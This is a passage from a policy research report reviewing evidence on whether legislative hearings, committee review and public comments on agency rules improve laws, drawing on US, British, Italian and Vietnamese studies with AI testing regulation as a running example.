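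The Brazilian result is encouraging because one meeting had an effect that lasted more than a year. But the researchers chose a simple policy that worked and faced little or no organised opposition. A mayor can also send letters without persuading two chambers and a president. An AI testing law has none of these advantages, and nobody yet has evaluations of it to present.

Legislators also respond to information about voters' opinions. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They gave district-level results to a randomly chosen half of the legislature, and those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Testimony from trade associations and unions might similarly show members who will be angry about a bill. That can make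 a law more representative, but not necessarily more likely to work.

### From testimony to the text of a bill

At the end of a Senate hearing on AI in September 2023, Senator Blumenthal told witnesses that he could go through his legislative framework and "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". Ban and colleagues quote this as an example of hearings working as intended. It is first-hand evidence that testimony changed a proposal, but a chair thanking witnesses has good reason to be generous, and he may have picked out the comments that agreed with him. It is also weak evidence that the information improved the law, because three years later he and Hawley were still asking for a vote on their testing bill.

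Some case studies have found that information from hearings affected the content of bills, but the selection problem makes these studies hard to interpret. Researchers cannot choose at random which bills get hearings, as they can choose which legislators get a briefing.

There is a little evidence on how information from committees affects the rest of the House. Ban (2023), in *Information and Party Influence in the U.S. Congress*, studied committee reports on bills from 1995 to 2021. When a report contained more information, members tried to amend the bill slightly more often, and members of the majority party supported it slightly less. Ban argues that members vote with their party unless they learn of a good reason not to, so party leaders benefit from limiting the information in reports.

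Both effects were small. Bills with reports attracted an average of only 0.65 attempted amendments, and about 90 per cent of the majority party voted for these bills. Ban does not present the result as proof that information caused the changes, and a complicated bill could lead to both a fuller report and more objections. There may also be few amendments because the majority's leaders often bar them.

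### Hearings that change what agencies do

Congress also holds hearings on how agencies carry out existing laws. These oversight hearings can have an effect even if no bill changes. In 2000, after failures of Firestone tires had killed more than a hundred people, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to set up, by mid-2002, a system for collecting data on accident claims. The agency was slow to do so. Members of a House subcommittee criticised its head at a hearing in February 2002, and nine months later the first phase of the system was ready. But members also complained at that hearing about an overdue rule on tire-pressure warnings, which was still unfinished more than two years later.

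Feinstein (2017), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, examined which outcome was more typical. He collected 14,431 "infractions" by federal agencies between 1991 and 2012, meaning criticisms in inspectors' reports, the Government Accountability Office's lists of problems, or editorials in the New York Times and Wall Street Journal. For each one, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on it within 12 months, and whether a similar criticism of the same agency appeared in the following 12 months.

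Congress doesn't choose subjects for hearings at random, so Feinstein matched each of the 5,202 infractions that led to a hearing with a similar one that did not. Each pair concerned the same subject in the same two-year Congress, and he also matched on nine other factors, including press attention, the type of agency and the political distance between agency, committee and chamber. The criticism recurred in 40.9 per cent of cases without a hearing and 33.3 per cent of cases with one. The rate was 18.5 per cent lower with a hearing, or about one fewer recurrence for every 13 infractions.

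The overall result was statistically significant, but the estimates for smaller groups were less certain. For the most politically sensitive infractions, the fall was 14.6 per cent and may have been due to chance. Feinstein also acknowledges that he could not match on some factors, such as how much an issue mattered to a donor or to a particular member.

His measure of recurrence is also rough. It would count a recurrence if an agency fixed one problem and then received a complaint about a different one in the same broad category. Newspapers may have stopped covering a problem after the hearing, which would look like an improvement. Even if the effect is real, it comes from members putting pressure on officials and is not evidence that the members learned anything.

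Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, used federal agencies' estimates of their own improper payments, a measure that depends less on press attention. Agencies make these estimates by auditing samples of their payments, and the total for the 2022 financial year was $247 billion. Both parties want that figure to fall, so there is little dispute about what a successful hearing would achieve. Ban and Hill compared agencies before and after their officials testified about improper payments, using other agencies to estimate what would have happened without the testimony.

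The share of improper payments fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year after a hearing in an analysis of whole agencies, and by 0.17 points in an analysis of individual programmes. The share rose in the year of a hearing, probably because agencies looked harder for mistakes. The average rate across programmes was 5.9 per cent in 2021, up from 4.0 per cent in 2005, despite dozens of hearings and several new statutes.

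The size of the effect depends on the method. When Ban and Hill assumed a single lasting change instead of a gradual one, the rate after a hearing was 1.5 points lower, a difference equal to a quarter of the 2021 average. A third method, designed to avoid comparing agencies with others that had already had hearings, gave imprecise estimates and no sign of a substantial effect.

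## Whether committee review produces better statutes

*Bypassing Congressional Committees* (2016) quotes the argument that regular order "will shine a light on all the problems in the bill", but few researchers have tested directly whether committee work produces better statutes. *Legislative Effectiveness and Institutional Design* (Howard and Provins, 2026) points out that much of the research on legislative rules looks only at final outcomes, such as whether a bill becomes law. Other studies have measured how the parties voted, how much the text changed and how clearly legislators wrote it.

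### Regular order and party votes

Many members of Congress say that committee work helps the parties compromise. The political scientists Curry and Lee tested this in *What Is Regular Order Worth?* (2020). They traced the history of 621 important laws that Congress passed between 1987 and 2016 and scored each on two indexes. The bill development index measures how far Congress used the traditional committee process to write the law, and the bill management index measures how open the process was once the bill reached the floor.

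Under the scoring described in *Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson 2023), a law's development counted as less regular if a chamber's committees held no hearing or issued no report. Its management counted as less regular if leaders restricted amendments, changed the text at the last minute, avoided a conference committee or ignored the House rule on how long members must have a bill before considering it. Motions to cut off debate in the Senate also counted.

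Curry and Lee found almost no relationship between how a law was developed and whether it passed on a party vote (one that divided the parties). Laws that leaders wrote behind closed doors were as likely to be bipartisan as laws that came through committee. The floor results supported their argument less strongly, because laws that went through a more closed floor process were more likely to pass on a party vote. Even so, among the laws with the least regular floor process, only 56 per cent in the House and 52 per cent in the Senate passed on a party vote. Leaders may also close the floor because they expect the other party to attack the bill, so the closed process may not be the cause of the division.

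This study's outcome measure is partisanship, a poor guide to a law's quality. Both parties may vote for a badly drafted law, especially after a crisis, and one party may pass a careful law alone.

The study also covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out any effect committees have on which bills fail. Suppose leaders take 100 bills straight to the floor and 60 pass, while committees handle another 100 and 20 pass. If half the laws from each route passed on party votes, the two routes look equally partisan, even though 40 more bills died on the committee route. The committees did useful work if most of those 40 were bad bills, and harm if most were good.

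Curry and Lee interviewed long-serving members and staff about why leaders bypass committees. One reason was speed. A staff member said that in an open markup "the bill gets weighed down in partisan attacks and nothing happens". Another was secrecy, which lets negotiators discuss a compromise before activists in either party can attack it and keeps lobbyists from following every step. Leaders can also trade across subjects, while a committee can look for solutions, or money to pay for them, only within its own area.

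These are good reasons to think that bypassing committees helps bills pass, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of the resulting laws, because keeping lobbyists out also keeps out people who know the subject. *Informative Committees and Legislative Performance in the American States* has a similar limitation. It found that state legislatures with more committees of the kind the informational theory recommends introduced fewer bills but processed them more efficiently. That could reflect better preparation, but a legislature can also pass bad bills efficiently.

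### Committee work that leaves no record

A law with no hearing or committee report may still have had committee review. Reynolds and Hanson argue that people confuse informal lawmaking with centralised lawmaking. Congress can write a bill in private while leaving most of the decisions to committee members, and leaders can dictate the content of a bill that goes through every public stage.

Reynolds and Hanson studied omnibus spending bills, which combine several of the 12 annual bills that fund the government. Members often attach unrelated measures because Congress has to pass the package to avoid a shutdown. The 2017 package, for instance, included a law on miners' health benefits and another on a land exchange in Alaska. Reynolds and Hanson found, from interviews and an analysis of the texts, that committees still decided which of these additions could go in and shaped their content.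 Ordinary members of both parties also got measures included.

Private scrutiny could make Curry and Lee's result understate the effect of committee review. Suppose committee scrutiny reduces the share of party votes from 50 per cent to 40, but half of the laws that appear to have skipped committee received the same scrutiny in private. The share of party votes among laws that appear to have skipped committee would then be 45 per cent, and the measured difference would be 5 points instead of 10. Any attempt to measure quality by counting hearings would have the same problem.

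Private scrutiny does not fully replace a hearing, though. Staff can ask engineers whether a testing requirement makes sense, but opponents cannot question the answers, and other members have no transcript to read. Some irregular laws also had little informal committee work behind them. Reynolds and Hanson accept that the 2017 tax law fits the usual picture of leaders writing a bill behind closed doors. It involved far fewer hearings, witnesses and reports than the 1986 tax reform to which its supporters compared it.

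### Open amendments to spending bills

Hanson and Drutman (2019), in *Does Regular Order Produce a More Deliberative Congress?*, studied the annual spending bills the House considered under open rules, which let members offer unlimited amendments. The minority party had substantial influence on these bills, and its members got some of their own proposals adopted. But members at the ideological extremes offered more amendments than others, and their amendments won less support and failed more often than those of moderates.

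An open process gives both parties a chance to shape a bill but makes the floor harder for the majority to manage, which Hanson and Drutman call the paradox of regular order. This difficulty partly explains why leaders close the process. Hanson and Drutman's study covers floor debate, so it does not show whether committees improve bills. It also does not measure whether the spending bills worked better after members amended them. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, an open floor discourages committees from putting work into bills.

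In earlier work on the Senate, Hanson (2016) found that senators preferred regular order but turned to omnibus packages because individual members could delay spending bills or use them to force votes on embarrassing amendments. He wanted to let a simple majority end debate on spending bills. He also suggested relaxing transparency requirements and bringing back earmarks, which direct money to particular projects. On his account, Congress may have to give up some openness to pass its committees' spending bills one at a time.

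### How much British committees change bills

The best evidence that committees change the text of laws comes from the United Kingdom. The House of Commons sends most bills to temporary committees, which examine them line by line. Party managers draw up the lists of members, and government MPs on a committee usually support the bill.

Judged by successful backbench amendments, bill committees appear to achieve very little. *Incorrect assumptions about bill committees can damage perceptions* (Thompson, 2016) reports that backbench MPs moved more than 17,000 amendments between 2000 and 2010, and that only 88 succeeded in committee, including some that corrected spelling mistakes.

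Thompson thinks these numbers leave out most of the effect of committee review. Ministers dislike accepting other people's amendments in committee, but they often promise to reconsider and then propose a similar change at report stage, when the bill returns to the whole House. She attributes more than 1,400 report-stage changes to committee discussions or amendments. Ministers also made 193 changes just before or during committee in response to members' amendments, and committees prompted over 125 changes to regulations and codes of conduct.

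One of her examples is a bill that banned prisoners from having mobile phones. The Conservative MP Andrew Rosindell noticed in committee that the bill did not cover other devices that could send messages. The minister rejected his amendment, then changed the wording himself at report stage to "electronic communications devices". Defenders of committee review expect it to catch flaws like this one, which would probably have mattered more as technology changed.

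In *Written evidence (LEG0058)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee, Thompson estimates that about ten report-stage changes per bill came from committee, compared with about three in J. A. G. Griffith's 1974 study. Her count relies on ministers saying that a change came from committee. Some ministers may have credited MPs out of politeness for changes that officials had already planned. Others never got to explain where an amendment came from, because the House voted on it without debate.

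Russell, Gover and colleagues' *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process* examined all 4,361 amendments proposed to 12 government bills between 2005 and 2012, instead of relying on ministers' statements.

| Stage | Amendments proposed | Agreed | Share agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | 1,200 | 160 | 13% |
| Commons report | 579 | 144 | 25% |
| Lords committee | 1,496 | 116 | 8% |
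| Lords report | 809 | 331 | 41% |
| Later stages | 277 | 213 | 77% |

Members of both Houses propose most amendments at committee stage, but Parliament agrees to a larger share at report stage. This is consistent with ministers listening in committee and later proposing their own versions, although many of the agreed amendments were technical ones from the government.

Non-ministers proposed 3,475 amendments. Parliament agreed to 125 of these but later overturned 99, leaving 26. To find less visible influence, the researchers grouped amendments that were proposed at different stages but would have had similar effects into 2,050 sequences. Non-ministers began 1,864 of these sequences, and 294 of those, about one in six, contributed to a change in policy, though one bill pushed the figure up.

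Opposition MPs told the researchers that they often proposed amendments only to make a minister explain a clause, and never expected them to become law. A low success rate for amendments is therefore a poor measure of whether the committee stage is useful.

Most of the government's own amendments also had little substance. *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament* (Russell, 2015) reports that over 60 per cent of the substantive ones came from Parliament. At least 50 of the 117 substantive government amendments that followed pressure from Parliament owed something to a select committee, a permanent cross-party group that investigates a subject or department. Select committees do not take bills through their formal committee stage, so studies that count only that stage would miss their influence. Select committees may also make departments more careful before a bill exists. One official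 said that their biggest influence was "the fear of having to appear in front of them".

### What evidence sessions added

Since the 2006–07 session, Commons bill committees have normally taken evidence before they begin line-by-line work. Over 1,400 witnesses appeared between 2007 and 2012. At a hearing on a 2008 health bill, an MP asked a judge, Lady Justice Smith, whether she would change anything else in the text. The bill required certain members of the panels that judge whether professionals are fit to practise to be "professionally qualified", and she said this should be "legally qualified". Nobody had raised the point in the main debate on the bill. The opposition proposed the change in committee, and the minister added his own version at report stage.

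Thompson found more than 100 occasions up to 2010 when MPs said that oral evidence had prompted an amendment. In committees that took evidence, MPs and the government each proposed about 50 per cent more amendments, but the success rate of MPs' amendments did not noticeably rise. These committees may have had more complicated bills, so the evidence sessions may not have caused the whole increase in amendments.

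The sessions also have some weaknesses that the theory of hearings predicts. Thompson says the government seems to dominate the choice of witnesses, and MPs complain of hearing from "the usual suspects". Detailed work may start only a few days after the last witness, which leaves little time to turn evidence into amendments.

Knowledgeable members seem to help. According to Democratic Audit's *The work of bill committees should not be underestimated*, 63 per cent of MPs on bill committees between 2000 and 2010 had relevant experience, and those members were twice as likely as the others to propose amendments. In her thesis, *Do committees make a difference?*, Thompson concluded that committees had much more effect when members knew the subject and made good use of oral evidence.

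These studies show that British committees change bills more than the official votes suggest. They do not establish that the changes were improvements, since a minister might accept a worse clause to avoid a rebellion. But the changes on prison phones and panel members look like clear gains in drafting.

### Clear drafting and short careers in Italy

The largest study of the quality of legal texts concerns Italy. Gratton, Guiso and colleagues (2021), in *From Weber to Kafka*, analysed 75,865 laws from 1948 to 2016, about 100 million words in all. They took four signs of poor drafting from style manuals for lawyers:

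- Long sentences are harder to understand and easier to interpret in different ways.
- Gerunds, in Italian legal prose, often hide who has to do what.
- Preambles list earlier laws that a reader must know first.
- References to other laws in the main text stop a law from making sense on its own.

The study compares the periods before and after 1987. Christian Democrats had led every government for decades, but the end of the Cold War and corruption scandals broke up the old party system. Coalitions then changed often, and an MP's expected career fell from 11.5 to 6.5 years.

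| Measure | 1948–87 | From 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Words of new law per quarter | 261,000 | 475,000 |
| Average pages per law | 3.7 | 12.8 |
| Average sentence length (characters) | 198 | 241 |
| Gerunds per 1,000 words | 0.46 | 1.91 |
| Laws with a preamble | 37% | 68% |
| References to other laws per 1,000 words | 6.2 | 11.7 |

The amount of new law nearly doubled, and all four measures of drafting got worse. The researchers found no similar break in Germany, which also went through the end of the Cold War and joined the European single market but kept a stable party system. German laws continued to cite about 2.7 other laws per 1,000 words.

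Gratton and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which politicians want voters to think they are competent. Competent politicians sometimes have a good reform to pass, while incompetent ones have only bad reforms. Passing a law makes a politician look competent until officials implement it and everyone can see whether it works. An incompetent politician who passes a law is betting that the parliament will end before then.

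Suppose half of politicians are competent, and half of those have a good reform. If officials have more than a two-thirds chance of implementing a law before the parliament ends, incompetent politicians pass nothing, because they would probably be found out. If the chance is 50 per cent, one in six incompetent politicians passes a bad law, and a quarter of all new laws are bad. If it is 20 per cent, 39 per cent of incompetent politicians pass a bad law, and 44 per cent of new laws are bad. Shorter parliaments make incompetent politicians less likely to be found out, and so does a backlog of earlier laws, which slows officials down.

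One study examined MPs in six parliaments between 1987 and 2008. It judged competence by comparing MPs' earnings with those of people of similar age and experience, using tax returns that voters could not easily see at the time. Laws from less competent MPs scored 18 per cent of a standard deviation worse on a combined measure of drafting. Among the individual measures, the difference was clearest for gerunds.

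In parliaments that lasted the full five years, less competent MPs, judged by their earnings, each got about 0.3 fewer laws passed than their colleagues, against an average of 0.9. In parliaments that ended after two years, there was almost no gap. Earnings are a rough measure of skill at making laws, since a successful surgeon may know nothing about drafting. But the result fits the theory that short parliaments encourage weaker politicians to legislate more.

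The model does not include hearings or committees, so the study is not evidence that skipping them made Italian laws worse. Over the same period, Parliament did spend less time debating laws, and governments increasingly bypassed it. Ordinary laws fell from 86 per cent of new legislation to 46 per cent, while executive orders rose from 14 to 32 per cent. Governments also called confidence votes on about one law in ten, up from one in a hundred. However, unstable coalitions could have caused both the hurried procedure and the bad drafting, and the researchers did not compare laws that had more committee time with those that had less.

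Their results can support either side of the argument about procedure. Only 8 per cent of Italian MPs' bills became law, and the rate for less competent MPs was two to seven percentage points lower, so parliamentary stages may have filtered out some weak bills. But a two-year procedure also leaves less time to see how a law works before the next election, which by the model's logic would encourage bad laws.

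CRCB (2015), a report from a Budapest research centre, found that faster lawmaking in Hungary after 2010 went along with less stable laws, weaker preparation and less public consultation. A new government took office in 2010, so it is hard to separate the effect of speed from that of the government's programme.

Poorly drafted laws seem to have economic costs. Giommoni, Guiso and colleagues, in *The Economic Costs of Ambiguous Laws*, found that Italy's highest court of appeal was more likely to disagree with lower courts in cases involving poorly written laws. They also used a reform that moved firms from one court to another, changing how much legal uncertainty each firm faced, and estimated that Italy's GDP would be 5 per cent higher if its laws were as clear as its constitution. That estimate extends results for individual firms to the whole economy, but if it is even roughly right, a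 committee that only clarified wording would be very valuable.

### Public approval

Procedure might also affect how people respond to a law after it passes. In *Congressional Processes and Public Approval of New Laws*, Curry (2019) ran two survey experiments, in 2014 and 2016. All participants read a newspaper-style description of an invented law. Some also read that congressional leaders had used "procedural hardball", straining the rules and bypassing the usual steps to win.

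People who read about the tactics approved of the law less. The effect was strongest among those whose party loyalties already inclined them to oppose the law. Curry invented the laws and varied only the account of how Congress passed them, so differences between hurried and slow bills cannot explain the result.

Curry's experiments partly support Waldron's view that fair procedure gives opponents a reason to accept a law. But Curry measured approval rather than acceptance, and people often obey laws they dislike. He also compared people who were told about hardball tactics with people who were told nothing about procedure, so the experiments do not show that people would approve more of a law if they knew it had gone through full hearings. Outside an experiment, most people never learn how a law passed.

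### Courts, corrections and results

American courts occasionally give committee records legal weight. *Judicial Review and the Legislative Process* (Frickey and Smith, 2001) describes Supreme Court cases about laws that limited the rights or powers of states. In a 2001 case, the Court searched the legislative record for a pattern of state misconduct that would justify letting people sue states. Hearings could therefore help a technology law survive in court if, for instance, it let people sue states over faulty benefits software. Frickey and Smith thought Congress could gather the evidence the Court wanted, but could not deliberate in the orderly way the judges seemed to assume.

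In *Constitutional Deliberation in Congress*, Pickerill examined the federal laws that the Supreme Court struck down between 1953 and 1997, along with the legislative histories of several important statutes. He mainly studied how the prospect of a court case affects debate in Congress. The struck-down laws cannot show whether committee work improves a law's chance of surviving in court, because there are no surviving laws to compare them with.

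No published study appears to have tested whether statutes that received more committee time survive court challenges more often, need fewer corrections or produce better results. The closest research on corrections measures how long statutes last before they are amended.

Courts strike down so few statutes that it is hard to tell whether committee review makes a law more likely to survive. Suppose they eventually overturn 2 per cent of laws that skipped committee and 1 per cent of laws that went through it. Researchers would need about 2,300 laws in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, but Curry and Lee found 621 important laws in 30 years.

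Corrections are more common, and researchers could study them using Britain's introduction of evidence sessions in 2006–07. They could compare how many drafting errors Parliament later had to fix in bills from just before and just after that session. As with New Zealand's 2011 rule change, they would have to allow for whatever else changed in those years.

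## Whether public comments improve rules

Researchers have compared proposed rules with final ones and learned a good deal about how often rules change after people comment. They have learned less about whether the comments caused the changes, and very few have tested whether the final rules work better.

### How much proposals change

Agencies change their proposed rules more than is usually assumed. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compares 954 proposed rules from 2016 to 2026 with their final versions. Leahey used software to break each rule into single obligations, such as "the operator must inspect the equipment", then looked for each one in the final text. Only 32 per cent survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 obligations disappeared, about 2,050 survived with modifications, and agencies added about 6,700 with no counterpart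 in the proposal. The survival rate ranged from about 19 per cent at the Interior Department to 57 per cent at the Treasury.

Leahey's software compares the structure of sentences, so if an agency rewrites a requirement without changing its meaning, the software may count it as lost. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, used language models to match provisions by meaning instead. Their dataset covers 42.3 million comments and 44 agencies over the same decade. In the 6,954 rulemakings where they could match the proposed and final versions, agencies kept 49 per cent of provisions as proposed, modified 8 per cent and dropped 43 per cent.

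Leahey's survival rate probably understates how many requirements last, but in both datasets agencies dropped provisions at least five times as often as they modified them. Leahey concludes that rulemaking works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing. If so, commenters may have a better chance of getting an agency to drop a requirement than to refine it, though his data cannot show whether commenters influenced these decisions.

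### Why a changed rule may owe nothing to comments

Agencies may revise a proposal because the White House objects, a new administration takes office, a court decides a related case, or their own staff notice a mistake. People also tend to comment on controversial rules, which agencies might revise heavily even without comments. The invented example below has a controversial rule and an uncontroversial one, each with 100 obligations, and comments have no effect on either.

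| | Contested rule | Quiet rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations that drew comments | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Of those, revised | 32 (80%) | 4 (40%) | 36 (72%) |
| Obligations that drew no comments | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Of those, revised | 48 (80%) | 36 (40%) | 84 (56%) |

Within each rule, the agency revises the same share of obligations whether or not anyone commented on them. Across all the rules combined, it seems to revise 72 per cent of the obligations that drew comments and 56 per cent of the rest.

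In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched 70,075 comments to individual obligations in 36 EPA rulemakings. The agency revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that drew five or more commenters, against 51.5 per cent of the others. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for obligations with five or more commenters, but the margin of error ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may have been no difference. Most of the obligations that the EPA revised had drawn no comment.

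Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference. The EPA revised 62.3 per cent of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 per cent of those with at least one supporter, a gap that could be due to chance. This gives little support to the idea that agencies decide by counting comments for and against. However, the sample leans towards rules that attracted a lot of attention, and a comment may matter more on an obscure rule.

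Shared wording is better evidence of influence, since an agency is less likely to arrive at a commenter's exact phrase by coincidence. Spangher and colleagues examined comments on provisions that agencies later modified. They judged that agencies copied wording from 10.8 per cent of these comments directly into the rule and adopted the substance of another 11.8 per cent in different words. For provisions that agencies added after the proposal, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent.

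These percentages leave out comments on provisions that never changed, so they overstate a typical commenter's chance of success. Some commenters may have borrowed their phrases from the agency, which often describes alternatives in its own notice. A language model made the judgements, and human checkers agreed with 80 per cent of a sample of 70.

Fan and Yao also describe a study by Love, who tracked the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the time that an agency cited a comment, it did not change the text in response. An agency's reply in the Federal Register is therefore weak evidence that a comment changed the rule.

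Agencies sometimes change rules because of comments, but usually only slightly. In *Deliberative Rulemaking* (2021), Wagner, West and colleagues cite Marissa Golden's 1998 finding that comments led to changes in eight of the ten rules she studied, but to a major change in only one. They also cite West's interviews with officials who had worked on 42 rules. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, its staff may have spent years on the analysis and on getting other offices to agree. A fundamental change could also mean another round of comments.

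### Three agencies

Wagner and colleagues' own study followed 125 rules, issued between the early 1980s and 2009, from the first entry in the public file to the final text. The rules came from three programmes: the EPA's chemical testing requirements for companies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) workplace standards, and the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) broadcasting rules. Law students coded the agencies' published replies to significant comments, noting whether the agency accepted each comment and whether the change made the rule stricter.

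| | EPA | OSHA | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Comments from companies and trade groups | 89% | About two-thirds | About two-thirds |
| Comments from public interest groups | 5% | 1%, plus 6% from unions | 3% |
| When most recorded contact took place | Before the proposal | Comment period and hearings | After the comment period |
| Direction of changes, where clear | 91% weaker | 51% stricter, 42% weaker | Weaker, by about two to one |

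The EPA's rules are the closest real equivalent to a rule requiring AI developers to test their models. The agency largely negotiated them with the chemical industry. On average, each rule's file recorded 28 contacts with outsiders before the proposal, eight comments, and 15 contacts afterwards. Public interest groups took no part in 31 of the 38 rules.

The EPA rejected 56 per cent of the suggestions in the comments and accepted 24 per cent, even though industry usually faced no opposition. But almost all the accepted suggestions came from industry, so overall the changes weakened the testing requirements, for instance by relying more on companies to monitor themselves.

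OSHA held hearings at which the parties could cross-examine each other's witnesses. At least one union commented on 87 per cent of OSHA's rules. Industry sent most of the comments, but the agency made slightly more changes that protected workers than ones that relaxed the rules.

OSHA's rule on concrete construction is one of the clearest examples of a comment process improving a rule. The agency had proposed letting builders attach loads such as scaffolding to a partly finished structure if the project's engineers or architects approved. Expert testimony persuaded it that neither would be likely to take those loads into account, so the final rule required approval from a "person qualified in structural design". People who work on building sites can easily spot this kind of mistake, which is hard for officials to see. OSHA's careful process also led to some of the longest delays in the federal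 government.

The FCC often started with open questions rather than a draft, settled some of them, and published further notices on the rest. It also let commenters reply to each other. Businesses often disagreed, so the FCC could hear both sides of a technical argument even when public interest groups stayed away. For example, broadcasters and satellite companies argued over a method of predicting television reception. Critics say that this long process favours companies that can afford to keep taking part. More than half of the recorded private communications with the agency took place after the comment period.

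The students could code only the comments that agencies chose to discuss, so an agency that ignored an awkward comment would look more responsive than it was.

### Who comments, and who gains

Anyone can comment on a rule, but businesses comment far more than anyone else. The Yackees' 2006 paper *A Bias Towards Business?* examined 40 lower-profile rules from four agencies. Businesses had sent 57 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 6 per cent. The Yackees found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules and that other commenters did not.

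*Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, found an even greater imbalance in comments on the EPA's limits on toxic air pollution. Industry sent an average of 35 comments on each rule, and public interest groups sent 2.4. More than half of the rules received no comments from public interest groups.

An agency could judge every comment fairly and still produce rules that favour business, because industry submits far more of them. If the EPA accepted 30 per cent of each side's comments on air pollution, purely on their merits, it would accept about ten industry comments on each rule and fewer than one from a public interest group. If each side mostly asks for changes that suit it, the rules would drift towards industry.

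This makes it hard to tell whether businesses win through influence or because they have better information. If influence explained their success, we might expect an agency to accept most suggestions from a powerful industry that nobody opposes. The EPA rejected most such suggestions on its chemical testing rules, although it issued 82 per cent of those rules under President Reagan, whose administration generally favoured business.

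If companies succeeded because of the information in their comments, agencies should accept more comments on subjects that companies understand better than officials do. OSHA's record fits this well. It accepted nearly two comments for every one it rejected on safety rules, which concern equipment and working practices that employers see every day. It rejected most comments on health rules, where it had its own scientists to judge the risks of substances such as asbestos. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's finding that agencies seemed more likely to accept suggestions from more sophisticated comments also fits. But sophisticated comments cost more to prepare, so favouring them also favours companies with specialist lawyers.

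The weakness of this argument is that companies may already have got what they wanted before the comment period. The EPA had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry before publishing each of its proposals on air pollution, and public interest groups were largely absent. A company that helped to write the proposal has little left to ask for in its comments, and the EPA can reject those requests without upsetting the company much.

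Early meetings can also be a good source of facts. One EPA official told Wagner and colleagues that companies knew much more about the toxicity of their own chemicals than the agency's toxicologists did. But a company can choose which facts to mention. An opponent with its own data would limit that, as in the earlier example of the AI testing company that hides a bad trial. Companies seldom faced such an opponent over the EPA's testing rules.

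Individual business comments probably succeed in large part because of the information they contain, while rules shift toward business overall because participation is unequal. If that is right, telling agencies to ignore business comments would deprive them of useful facts. Paying independent experts to comment, or publishing drafts before the private meetings begin, would do more to correct the bias.

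Fan and Yao found that, among heavily discussed EPA obligations, organisations made up most of the commenters on 87 per cent of those the agency only reworded, but on 57 per cent of those it changed in substance. Organisations seem to comment on different kinds of rules from individuals, and may often be asking for clarification. However, Fan and Yao had to guess from the titles of comments which ones came from organisations, a category that includes charities and unions as well as companies.

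### Writing for the judge

A comment can be worth sending even if the agency rejects it. Comments put data and studies on the public record, which opponents of the rule can later use in court. A company might therefore write a long technical objection mainly to prepare a lawsuit, and the agency might change the rule to avoid one.

Brian Libgober and Steven Rashin read comments on high-stakes financial rules to see how often commenters threatened to involve the courts or Congress. According to Fan and Yao's summary, few did, and most comments were purely informational. This is some evidence against the view that commenters succeed by intimidation, but it doesn't rule it out. Commenters don't have to make explicit threats, because an agency's lawyers know that a detailed objection may reappear in a legal brief.

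The lawsuits suggest that early access matters. Industry supplied most of the input before the EPA proposed its air pollution rules, and most of the court challenges to those rules came from public interest groups. Wagner suggests that companies had nothing left to sue over. Industry challenged the substance of only three of the 38 chemical testing rules. By contrast, nearly every OSHA health standard faced a court challenge, despite the lengthy hearings. Letting all sides take part does not necessarily reduce litigation and may give more people material for a lawsuit.

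### Mass comment campaigns

In 2017 the FCC received about 25 million comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over others. Many came from mass comment campaigns, and the total is more than half of all the comments in Spangher and colleagues' ten-year dataset.

The informational theory predicts that such campaigns will change little, and the law is consistent with that prediction. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read public comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider what comments argue, but not how many they receive.

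Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at EPA rules. Wagner and colleagues take the results as a sign that agencies give such comments little weight. A campaign may still help its organisers if it attracts press coverage, recruits members or catches a politician's attention. Officials can also learn from the number of comments that a rule they thought was routine will be controversial.

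But the comment totals can be wrong. The form on regulations.gov, the government's main website for comments, used to ask people how many others their comment represented, and the site added whatever number they entered to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a federal land management proposal, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September 2026.

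More than half of the FCC rules in Wagner and colleagues' study drew comments from individuals, usually a dozen or fewer, and many were personal rather than form letters. Researchers and agencies looking for substance can easily screen such comments out. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in comments on AI policy, excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80 per cent of them from individuals. Most short comments probably contain little evidence, but a nurse could explain in one page why a proposed hospital rule would not work on a night shift.

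### An experiment on compliance in Vietnam

Individual cases such as OSHA's concrete rule show that comments can improve a rule's text, but not how often they do. One possible test is whether rules need correcting after they take effect, and the available figures are not encouraging. The EPA later revised all 38 of its chemical testing rules, usually under pressure from the companies they covered. All 38 had gone through notice and comment, so the figures include no rules made without comments for comparison.

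Malesky and Taussig did have a comparison group. Their study, *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* (Malesky and Taussig, 2019), is a randomised experiment with 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi. The Vietnamese government was drafting a regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. A business association with close ties to the government visited the firms in late 2014 and early 2015, and the researchers assigned each firm at random to one of three groups:

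- 388 firms watched a general video about the association's work on draft regulations.
- 295 firms received the draft and watched a video explaining 11 of its main clauses.
- 517 firms received the same information and then answered questions about the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it.

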